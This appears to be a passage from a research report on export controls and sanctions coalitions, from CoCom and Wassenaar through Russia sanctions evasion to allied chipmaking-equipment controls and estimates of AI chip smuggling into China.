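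Smuggling is ambiguous evidence of how well CoCom worked. According to a magazine report that Wrubel cites, the Soviet Union illegally obtained about 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s. This shows that CoCom's controls were evaded on a large scale, but also that the Soviet Union could not easily buy these goods legally and thought them worth a large intelligence operation. Smuggling could also be slow, as with the Toshiba machines, which took several years to obtain and set up.

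Soviet engineers also copied Western designs, which left them behind the originals. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's copies went into production in the early 1970s. The controls explain only part of such delays. *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (Galeev and Sastry) uses Soviet archives to show how badly the country distributed what it acquired. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all competed for the same IBM computer. Unrestricted imports would have reduced the shortage, but planners would still have had to decide who got the machines.

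Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom "worked", then call its results "mixed", and both descriptions are defensible. CoCom probably delayed the Soviet Union by some years in computing and precision tools, at modest cost to its members. No one can say how many years, because the Soviet economy would have lagged even without an embargo.

CoCom's embargo cost its members little. In the early 1980s, trade with the Eastern bloc was about 2 to 6 percent of the larger European countries' total trade, and controlled goods were a fraction of that. The big chip toolmakers now depend far more heavily on China. CoCom's members also had less reason to fear retaliation, because the Soviet Union had no equivalent of China's dominance in rare earths. They still quarrelled often, and the same governments may quarrel more over chips.

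### What replaced CoCom

By 1990 the Soviet threat was fading. That June, CoCom's members removed 30 entries from the industrial list and agreed to write a much shorter one. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and Western governments now wanted Russia as a partner. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and promised to keep their controls in the meantime, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They closed CoCom in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with Russia as a founding member.

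The National Academies credited CoCom's relative success to the fact that it named its targets, mattered to every member's security and made decisions by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no named target. Its members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons anywhere, and in the 1990s they were mainly worried about countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

Members also lost their veto over one another's exports when Wassenaar replaced CoCom. If the Netherlands approves the sale of a listed machine, no other member can block it. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a government must tell the others when it licenses a sale that one of them has refused in the previous three years, but it has up to 60 days to do so. Such a notice might embarrass a government that lets its firms fill orders other members refused, but it can come too late to stop the sale.

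Members kept their veto over the common list, so any of them can keep a new technology off it, including Russia, whose war in Ukraine has made it a target of most other members' controls. In an explanatory text, the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the shrinking number of agreed changes. Members still updated the list in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), but SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions.

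In 2024 American and European officials discussed expelling Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or continuing without it, an idea analysts called "Wassenaar minus one" (WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024)). The arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia could presumably block its own expulsion. Others have proposed a new CoCom for chips.

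### Copying controls without Russia

Governments have instead begun to adopt the blocked controls in their national laws. The United States, Japan, Britain and several EU countries have introduced similar new rules on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the United States also waived some licence requirements for countries with matching rules.

The Commission could change the common EU list only in line with commitments that member states had accepted in organisations such as Wassenaar, where Russia could block new controls. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* describes a solution the Commission proposed in 2024. If Russia blocks an item that every EU government supports, each government can still commit, as a Wassenaar member, to control it, and the Commission can treat these commitments as grounds for adding the item to the EU list.

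The governments told the Commission in May 2025 that they had all done this, and the first additions took effect that November. A second set took effect on November 20, 2026. It covers some advanced computing chips, tools for cleaning single wafers, and equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

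An EU country can also act before the others agree. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that once a country puts an item on its national list and the Commission publishes the list, any other EU government may require a licence for the same item. France can therefore stop a company from avoiding a Dutch control by exporting through France. But France does not have to act, and under CoCom the other members would have had a say in the Dutch decision.

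Copying controls is faster than waiting for Russia to agree to them, and it works for governments that already agree with each other. It does little to settle disagreements such as the one over ASML, because the EU list only requires a company to apply for a licence and lets the company's own government decide whether to grant it. The Netherlands could require a licence for every machine that worries the United States and still approve the sales.

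## Who breaks multinational sanctions, and why

Economic sanctions provide many more cases than CoCom for studying which governments fail to cooperate. A government that imposes sanctions restricts trade or finance with another country, the target, usually to make it change its behaviour. Scholars have collected hundreds of cases dating from 1914 onward. Some governments join the leading country and later drop out, while others never join and let their firms take over the business that sanctioning countries give up.

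### Why larger coalitions did not succeed more often

Research from the 1990s suggested that sanctions did not work better when more countries joined them, even though a target with fewer places left to trade should give in sooner. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, counted at least four studies in which the successful sanctions had the least cooperation behind them. By then, no statistical test had found a significant positive link between cooperation and success.

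Drezner worked with 110 cases from 1914 to 1990 that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott had collected:

| Cooperation with the leading country | Cases | Share of the target's trade with sanctioning countries | Cost to the target (share of GNP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18% | 1.0% |
| Minor | 24 | 20% | 1.9% |
| Modest | 15 | 38% | 2.1% |
| Significant | 10 | 56% | 3.6% |

Broad coalitions were rare. They hurt the target more than narrower ones did, but they didn't extract more concessions. A coalition to deny China chips doesn't need concessions, so harm to the target is a closer measure of its success.

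Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) used the same collection to study how coalitions form. It found that other governments joined more readily when the leading country bore heavy costs itself and when an international organisation called for the sanctions. A leader that gives up its own sales is less likely to abandon the policy or take its partners' customers. Washington signalled this commitment by restricting its own toolmakers first, and weakened the signal by approving H200 sales to China.

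An organisation also lets the state leading the sanctions offer members concessions on other issues. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain persuaded the European Community to ban Argentine imports. Italy and Ireland stopped applying the ban in May, but the other members kept it until the war ended. Martin argued that Britain maintained their support partly by making concessions in talks about the Community's budget.

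Martin also saw sanctions as contagious, because each country gains more from joining when others have joined. This is the opposite of free riding under the sum rule, and closer to the weakest-link rule. For the same reason, one country's departure gives the others a reason to leave.

### Coalitions that fell apart after the deal

Drezner considered three reasons why broad coalitions might achieve so little. They might form mainly in the hardest disputes, the principles that united them might make compromise with the target impossible, or their members might break their agreement.

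He found no support for the first two. Cooperation was not significantly related to territorial disputes or to hostility between the two sides. Appeals to the principle that borders should not be violated, which might make demands rigid, did not make sanctions last longer.

The third explanation fitted better. Without the backing of an international organisation, more cooperation went with significantly smaller concessions, but with that backing it went with larger ones. Drezner's estimates suggest that a broad coalition wins slightly larger concessions than a country acting alone if an organisation backs it, and much smaller ones if none does. But an organisation backed the sanctions in only 24 cases. Organisations also tend to endorse measures that their members already support, so that prior agreement may explain some of the effect.

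Drezner concluded that governments did more damage to sanctions than smugglers did. Larger coalitions without an international organisation imposed higher costs on the target, which should not have happened if private evasion were the main problem. He blamed "backsliding", in which a government joins the sanctions and later reverses its decision. In a chip coalition, this would be defection.

His main example is the American grain embargo of January 1980, a response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the other big exporters (Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community) promised not to replace American sales. Within days Moscow offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina withdrew its promise and signed a five-year supply agreement that April. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union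 imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

The exporters broke ranks without disagreeing about the threat. They had all disapproved of the invasion, but any of them could supply the product, and the target could afford to pay one of them to sell first. The closest equivalent in the chip coalition is immersion lithography machines, which both Dutch and Japanese companies make. When only ASML makes a machine, China can still try to win over the Dutch government, but there is no competitor that might start a rush to sell.

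Drezner's result does not settle whether the Dutch dispute with Washington is over broken promises or over what the Dutch agreed to. His tests take a government's initial promise as given, so they cannot show whether it promised too little, which is the American complaint about the Netherlands.

### Newer data

Bapat and Morgan's *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) used a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, contrary to earlier studies. A dataset that starts only when sanctions begin leaves out targets that gave in to a threat. If large coalitions often win at the threat stage, older data would have made them look less effective than they are.

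The newer data also supported an explanation based on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved. Each new member adds pressure when a coalition has a single demand, but when members want several things, the target can satisfy some of them and isolate the rest. An institution can keep members to a common demand.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, then tested which of the many proposed explanations held up across different statistical models. International institutions and severe costs to the target consistently mattered. So the two generations of research reach different conclusions about coalitions in general, but both find that an institution helps.

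The size of the institution may matter too. Bryan Early and Robert Spice argue in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014), an essay for Cato Unbound, that small bodies such as the EU should be far better at getting their members to cooperate than large ones such as the United Nations. The three governments that control chipmaking equipment are a small group, but they have no organisation of their own.

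### Firms that want profit and governments that want influence

Countries outside the coalition can also defeat it. *Busted Sanctions* (Early, 2015) examined 96 cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002 and found two kinds of "sanctions buster".

The more common kind of sanctions breaker profits from trade. Sanctions leave the target short of goods and willing to overpay, so firms in other countries sell to it. They usually operate where this is easiest, in a country with close commercial ties to the target, good transport links and a tolerant government. One such country could greatly reduce the chance that American sanctions would succeed.

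The other kind of sanctions buster gives aid, which costs money, so it needs a strong political motive. The Soviet Union gave aid to Cuba, and China has given it to North Korea. Early's chapter *What Are Sanctions Busters?* reports that China sent North Korea an average of 195,000 tons of food a year between 1996 and 2005. By 2012, China accounted for 84 percent of North Korea's trade.

The United Arab Emirates was Early's main example of the commercial kind. It had been Iran's trading post for most of the time since American sanctions began in 1979, and the trade accelerated after the UAE formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. Early counted more than 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses in Dubai and over 200 ships leaving for Iran each day.

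In 2012, when sanctions cut Iran off from international banking, Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira, which Iranians used to buy gold. Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates jumped from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Most of that gold left through Istanbul's airport, typically in couriers' hand luggage. Emirati customs rules let each visitor bring in 50 kilograms.

### Why allies break sanctions

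Turkey belongs to NATO and the Emirates had an American defence pact, and Early found such ties typical of sanctions-breakers. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (2009) examined 77 cases between 1950 and 1990 and found that a country's close allies were more likely than other states to break its sanctions. The later, larger study reached the same conclusion and named Britain, Canada and Japan as examples of likely sanctions-breakers.

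He argues that an ally's firms want to trade with the sanctioned country, and that their government can protect them because the United States values the alliance too much to punish it severely. A small hostile country lacks this protection. Olson and Zeckhauser gave a similar reason for a large ally's weak bargaining position in NATO.

South Africa shows how a government can join sanctions and still let its firms profit from them. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan all had limited sanctions while the United States applied harsher ones from 1985 to 1991. Because all four were major trading partners of South Africa and their trade with it grew, Early classified them as sanctions busters. This evidence is weaker than it looks because he measured trade in dollars, and the dollar lost about half its value against the yen and the German mark between early 1985 and the end of 1987. Part of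 the measured growth in Japanese and German trade therefore came from exchange rates.

Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, raised a more general objection. American allies may trade more with a target country even without sanctions, so the test should be whether the alliance makes a bigger difference to trade once sanctions begin. Golub compared trade between 71 targets and 199 other countries, in years with and without American sanctions, from 1950 to 2006.

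Golub found no sign that American allies broke sanctions more than other countries during the Cold War. This conflicts with Early's first study, which covers the same period. For the years after 1991, Golub found that they did. For a country that did 1 percent of its trade with the target, an American defence pact was associated with 24 percent more trade with the target in ordinary years and 42 percent more during sanctions. For exports to the target, the figures were 17 and 49 percent. Heavy dependence on trade with the target did not lead countries without an American alliance to break sanctions.

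Golub's results also count against the view that the leading country can compel others. During the Cold War, a country's weakness relative to the United States did not affect how far it broke sanctions. Afterwards, weaker countries traded more than usual with targets. But the data end in 2006, before the United States made heavy use of secondary sanctions, which punish foreign firms and banks for dealing with a target.

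Even a persistent sanctions buster can change its mind when it feels threatened. Three decades of American pressure had not persuaded the Emirates to cut off trade and finance with Iran. The Institute for Financial Integrity (2026) reports that they did so in August 2026, after Iranian attacks on Emirati ships.

### How Western goods still reached Russia

The coalition that sanctioned Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the largest recent test of multinational sanctions. It includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and most other rich economies, so few US allies were left to take over the coalition's trade with Russia. Turkey took over some of that trade, and China, which had imposed no sanctions, took over much more.

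Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, found that direct EU exports of banned goods to Russia fell sharply and immediately. Meanwhile, EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose several times faster than those countries' economies could explain. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks.

Some of the goods never reached these countries. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compared the exports that sending countries recorded with the imports that the receiving countries recorded. The two figures nearly matched before 2022. Then the gap widened abruptly, to more than $2 billion a year across the three countries, and it was widest for sanctioned goods. Trucks normally cross Russia to get there, and much of the cargo apparently stayed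 in Russia.

New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions but replaced little of the lost trade. In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) estimated that re-exports and lost cargo together offset less than 10 percent of the sanctions' impact, although they offset more than half for numerous individual products. If those are the products an army needs, the sanctions can fail seriously despite the low average.

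Russia replaced more of its imports by buying directly from China and Turkey. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) found that Russian imports of most sanctioned technology were considerably lower in the first half of 2023 than two years earlier. Imports of some products rose, and China was by far the largest supplier.

Exporters in loyal countries were also involved, whether or not they knew where the goods were going. A Brookings analysis identified German and Italian companies as the main source of the EU's extra exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus. These sales were a "rounding error" for both economies, so stopping them would have cost almost nothing. The Institute of International Finance, whose figures appear in bne IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom as sanctions on Russia*, found strong overall export growth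 in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. The governments of these three countries are among those that fear Russia most and want to stop it, but a trading company there can still profit from a shipment to Bishkek.

The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and of industrial goods that June. The missing trade in dual-use goods then shrank somewhat compared with other goods. Later, the traffic also moved between countries. The Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions* reports that the Armenian route almost stopped in 2025, as Armenia grew closer to the United States. Its *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* reports that Russian imports of some critical goods through Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased that year.

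### What Russia pays

Evasion has made sanctioned goods more expensive for Russia. Between 2021 and 2024, the prices of controlled goods exported from China rose by 87 percent for Russia and 9 percent for other buyers, according to a study by Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland (The Moscow Times, 2025). Turkish exporters charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more for sanctioned goods (Fortune, 2025).

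These price rises can make trade figures misleading. RBC-Ukraine reports that the price Russia paid for Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent. Russia therefore spent about 50 percent more on fewer bearings, and the spending figures alone would make it look as if the controls had failed.

The premium for electronics and other battlefield goods may be larger. The coalition keeps a list of "common high priority" items that Russian weapons need, such as chips, transceivers and bearings. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, estimates that the premium Russia pays China for these items reached about 300 percent in 2025, which makes the price roughly four times the usual one. In *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report that the premium across all suppliers is considerably lower.

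Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers combine different products, treat extreme values and choose a normal price, according to the full report by the KSE Institute (2026). Some alternative methods gave contradictory results. A buyer that switches to better bearings also appears to pay a premium, because customs data record weight and value but not quality. Russia has published no full customs data since 2023, so researchers rely on what its suppliers report (KSE Institute, 2026, earlier edition).

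Estimates from several methods show that Russia pays more for sanctioned goods, and indirect routes also add delay and uncertainty. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola 2026) concludes that sanctions have limited the money and technology available for the war but cannot end it without continued support for Ukraine.

### Pressure on banks and buyers

In December 2023 the coalition began to put more pressure on intermediaries. The United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. In the same week the EU adopted a "no re-export" rule. Since March 2024, the rule has required European exporters of certain sensitive goods to include a contract clause that bars buyers in most countries outside the coalition from sending the goods on to Russia.

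Banks were a sensible target because Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov had found that products whose sellers usually rely on bank finance went through intermediaries much less often. Chinese banks became more cautious after the American threat, and China's exports to Russia were about 16 percent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier. They recovered enough to finish the year slightly higher. The European clause and the American threat came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The clause depends on a buyer's promise, which a shell company can give and then break.

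The threat of sanctions can reduce trade before anyone is penalized. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that trade with Russia fell many months before sanctions covered it, and that some trade fell without ever being sanctioned. Companies apparently left early in case sanctions reached them later. But threats need enforcement to stay believable, and *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2021) notes that few governments invest much in enforcing sanctions.

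China's trade with Russia shrank in 2025, then grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2026. Chinese exports to Russia reached $61 billion in that half, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026), and were on course for a record year. These totals include cars and clothes as well as controlled goods, so they are weak evidence about military supplies, but they suggest that secondary sanctions have not driven Chinese companies out of the Russian market.

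### Strains inside the coalition

All EU members must agree to renew the main sanctions on Russia every six months, which gives each one regular chances to bargain. Hungary has used them most. In 2022 it obtained an exemption from the EU's oil embargo for crude that arrives by pipeline. The exemption weakened the embargo by letting Hungary keep buying Russian oil, but the rest of the embargo went ahead.

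The United States has also moved away from its partners. In September 2025 the EU and Britain lowered the maximum price at which their shippers and insurers may handle Russian oil, but the United States did not. A month later it imposed its own sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies. IAI, an Italian research institute, argues that foreign policy disagreements and a loss of trust make similarly close transatlantic coordination hard to imagine again.

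On Drezner's account, such doubts about the leader should have set off a rush to leave, but by mid-2026 that had not happened and the export controls were still in force. The EU's rules bind its members, unlike the grain exporters' promise. Most European governments also see Russia as a direct danger, so they have their own reasons to keep the controls whatever Washington does. Both supports are weaker for the Dutch and Japanese chip controls.

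### Higher prices for chips than for bearings

A price premium may hurt an AI developer more than an army. Suppose a million-dollar missile needs $1,000 worth of foreign chips. A 300 percent premium on the chips adds $3,000, or 0.3 percent, to the missile's cost. An AI company with $1 billion to spend can buy about 33,000 processors at $30,000 each, but only about 18,000 at an 87 percent premium. Months of delay also hurt the AI company more, because chips go out of date quickly. Controls that leak can therefore still reduce China's compute substantially.

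Smugglers prefer goods that are valuable for their weight, which makes AI chips harder to control than the machines that make them. Turkish couriers could carry billions of dollars in gold because a kilogram was worth about $53,000. An H200 plug-in card weighs less than two kilograms, is worth more than $15,000 per kilogram, and works without a visit from Nvidia's engineers. An EUV machine, by contrast, weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in some 40 containers, and needs ASML's staff to assemble and maintain it.

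Large machines can reach sanctioned buyers, as the Toshiba case showed, but usually only with the seller's help. A chip can pass through five owners without its maker's knowledge, so the maker's compliance does much less to keep it from those buyers.

China is also worse off than Russia in one respect. Russia replaced most of its lost Western supplies by turning to a large industrial power outside the coalition. China has no such supplier for the most advanced chips or lithography machines, so it must make its own substitutes or obtain the coalition's goods indirectly. If Early is right about who profits from that indirect trade, the most likely intermediaries are open trading centres on good terms with Washington, such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates.

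## What has leaked from the chip controls since 2022

China openly bought most of the chipmaking machines it has obtained from coalition countries, from companies that had a licence or did not need one. Many of the coalition's AI chips reached China through traders who misled their suppliers, and Chinese companies rented others that stayed abroad. The machine sales are evidence of how much each government was willing to restrict, while chip smuggling mainly shows how well companies and customs officers checked for it.

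### China's equipment purchases

Three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), ASML and Tokyo Electron sell an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The companies' accounts give roughly this breakdown, in billions of dollars:

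| Supplier country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Applied Materials, Lam, KLA) | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| Netherlands (ASML) | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Japan (Tokyo Electron) | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| All five companies | 22 | 28 | 38 |

Each company has its own financial year, and the columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

American sales of chipmaking equipment to China did not grow in 2023, the first full year of the American controls, while ASML's more than doubled. Part of ASML's increase came from machines that Chinese customers had ordered earlier, when the company could not build them fast enough. American, Dutch and Japanese sales to China all rose in 2024. The American companies sold China about $19 billion of equipment in their 2025 financial years. ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall sharply in 2026.

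Chinese factories bought equipment fastest when they knew a rule was coming. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its controls until July and the Netherlands until September. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) cites Chinese customs data showing equipment imports of $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

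The same thing happened with particular models. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion lithography machines. Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, but orders for the next model down, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. Factories can make 7-nanometre chips on the older model by printing a single layer in several passes, although this is slower and spoils more chips. The Netherlands did not require a licence for the older machines until September 2024, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*.

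### Who sold to restricted companies

Chinese companies on American restriction lists shifted their purchases from American toolmakers to allied ones, according to the House committee's figures. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were on a list at the time, 56 percent less than in 2022. ASML sold such companies $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, together more than triple what the two had sold to listed companies in 2022.

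The comparison changes if it includes Chinese companies that Washington restricted only after toolmakers had sold to them. Companies on the lists by February 2025 provided 20 percent of the 2024 worldwide revenue of two American toolmakers and 19 percent of the combined revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron. American rules stopped sales to particular companies, but American toolmakers sold to others that took over the same work.

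Lam's sales to already restricted buyers fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. The committee thinks Lam may have moved about $2 billion of sales to other Chinese companies, many of which Washington restricted in December 2024. The committee does not claim that any toolmaker broke the law.

Washington also licensed many sales to SMIC, which it had put on its own list in December 2020. Officials reviewed most applications to supply the company case by case. Between 2021 and 2024, two toolmakers filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. When the committee examined them, officials had approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved sales were very likely for making older kinds of chip. Even so, the United States was more restrained than its allies mainly towards companies it had listed,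 and not always towards those.

### What the three countries' rules cover

The three governments restrict similar machines at the most advanced level. The gaps lie in everything else that a factory needs:

| What the rule covers | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed machines | More than three dozen types of tool used only for advanced chips, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Advanced lithography and some other tools, under licence | 23 types of equipment, under licence, with no presumption of denial |
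| Named buyers | Nearly all American goods for companies on the Entity List | No general list, but limits on some tools for some buyers | A list tied to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, plus limits on some tools for some buyers |
| End use | Any American item for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips | Mainly weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
| Servicing and advice | A licence for Americans who support advanced Chinese factories | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
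| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | A licence for items used to make chipmaking equipment in China | No equivalent in the 2023 understanding | No equivalent in the 2023 understanding |

CSIS wrote in March 2025 that no ally had publicly imposed controls on named Chinese AI and chip companies. In October 2025, the House committee wrote that both allies limit sales of specified tools to particular buyers. Both accounts can be right, because a licensing office can refuse sales to one factory and approve them for another without publishing a list.

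Some chipmaking tools are useful for both old and new chips. A rule based on named buyers or end use can restrict these tools for advanced chipmaking, whereas adding them to a list of banned machines would also block sales to factories that make older chips, such as those in washing machines. The American rules therefore let ordinary Chinese factories buy these tools, and some of the tools may end up making advanced chips. The allied rules have the same weakness and also let advanced factories buy more of these tools.

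A factory cannot keep its machines competitive without servicing from the manufacturer. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, which news reports say it is upgrading. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its repair subsidiaries in China. American officials had not yet ruled on any of the applications that the House committee reviewed. But ASML needs no American licence for most of what it ships from the Netherlands, so the wait did not necessarily cut the two companies off from its support.

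### Missing powers and missing will

Some of the gaps exist because allied governments lack legal powers that the United States has. According to CSIS, no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and European governments must use sanctions law to restrict a particular company. If a control does not apply extraterritorially, a company can avoid it by moving production abroad.

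After Japan began requiring individual licences in July 2019 for chemicals going to South Korean chipmakers, Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. In principle, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker with factories abroad could do the same, although the American rule of December 2024 covers many tools made in places such as Malaysia and South Korea.

Sales of older immersion machines continued even though the Netherlands and Japan had the legal authority to restrict them. The Netherlands controlled advanced machines under an EU provision that lets members restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a 1949 law. Both could have added more machines at any time, as the Dutch government did in September 2024, a year and a half after announcing its first list. CSIS accepts that poor American diplomacy may explain some of the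 allies' reluctance, but concludes that a lack of legal authority alone cannot.

Other governments have found ways to act when they wanted to. South Korea has used an industrial secrets law to stop companies from transferring chip technology to China, even when the technology has no link to weapons. Taiwan restricts its citizens and companies from helping the Chinese chip industry. Both have large chipmakers to protect, so these rules bring them a private benefit that a ban on Dutch servicing might not bring the Netherlands. In June 2025, three months after the CSIS study, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of controlled buyers. Just Security reports that a trade agreement with Washington also obliges Taiwan to adopt the foreign direct product rule in return for better access to the American market.

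In 2022, the allies' lack of legal powers was a good explanation for the gaps in their controls. In the four years since, a government that wanted to restrict servicing or sales to named buyers could have asked its parliament for the power. The remaining gaps are mostly a matter of choice, though that does not show whether the Dutch and Japanese governments are free riding or sincerely think wider controls would do little good.

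### Which tools held

The ban on extreme ultraviolet machines has worked as a chokepoint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes SMIC's inability to get past 7 nanometres to American and allied equipment controls. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent this decade. TSMC can already fit about twice as many transistors into the same area.

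Immersion lithography machines were a weakest link in the controls. Chinese factories replaced a banned ASML machine with a slightly worse ASML model, so competition between ASML's own models, not between countries, weakened the control. A government can lose much of the value of a chokepoint it controls by setting the technical limit too high, even if no other country defects.

Controls on etching and deposition tools were only as strong as those of the least strict coalition member, as Tokyo Electron's sales to listed buyers show. Chinese suppliers are also gaining ground in these tools. They held 14 percent of China's chipmaking equipment market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, mostly outside lithography.

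High-bandwidth memory was a chokepoint that closed late. Washington controlled it only in December 2024, and Huawei had already stockpiled large amounts. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, they found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. (A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit.)

Epoch AI estimates that stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory will go into about 510,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026, and that the stockpile will then run out. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the computing power it produces could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

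### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from the cases and sellers they can see. They usually count in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's processing power as a multiple of that of the H100, an Nvidia processor introduced in 2022.

CNAS (2025) made the first detailed estimate in June 2025. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings that gave stock averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, a figure that CNAS called patchy and probably unreliable. It combined this evidence with press reports on the number of sellers and the size of their deals, and estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of about 20,000 to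 800,000.

The most complete estimate since then is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April. It puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways:

- **Diversion.** Researchers listed the cases in indictments and press investigations where chips had left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.
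- **Resale.** They multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the likely volume each one handled, then added chips that bypassed these sellers. This gave a median of about 700,000.

The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Suppose investigators and journalists have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If they have found 80 percent of the smuggling, the total is 250,000. If they have found 25 percent, which is Epoch AI's median guess, it is 800,000, and if they have found 10 percent, it is 2 million. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

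The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. About 90 percent of that comes from two cases, one involving servers from the American company Super Micro and the other involving the Singaporean company Megaspeed. No court has yet established what happened in either case, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, well within Epoch AI's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both estimates draw on CNAS's work. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale method uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Epoch AI then averaged its two methods, which narrows its range, although some of the same cases appear in both.

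Customs data provide a more independent check. An analysis from September 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Economists used similar comparisons to find goods that had disappeared on the way to Central Asia. If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers priced like those in the Super Micro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or just over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for all routes. Some of the gap could come from servers without AI chips, or from officials classifying the same goods differently.

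The cases documented in individual records add up to much less than the billions estimated above. The American research group C4ADS searched procurement documents and trade data and found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million (C4ADS 2026). These well-documented cases total about $15 million, so the larger estimates rest mostly on a few big alleged schemes and on assumptions about how many others there are.

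### Super Micro and Megaspeed

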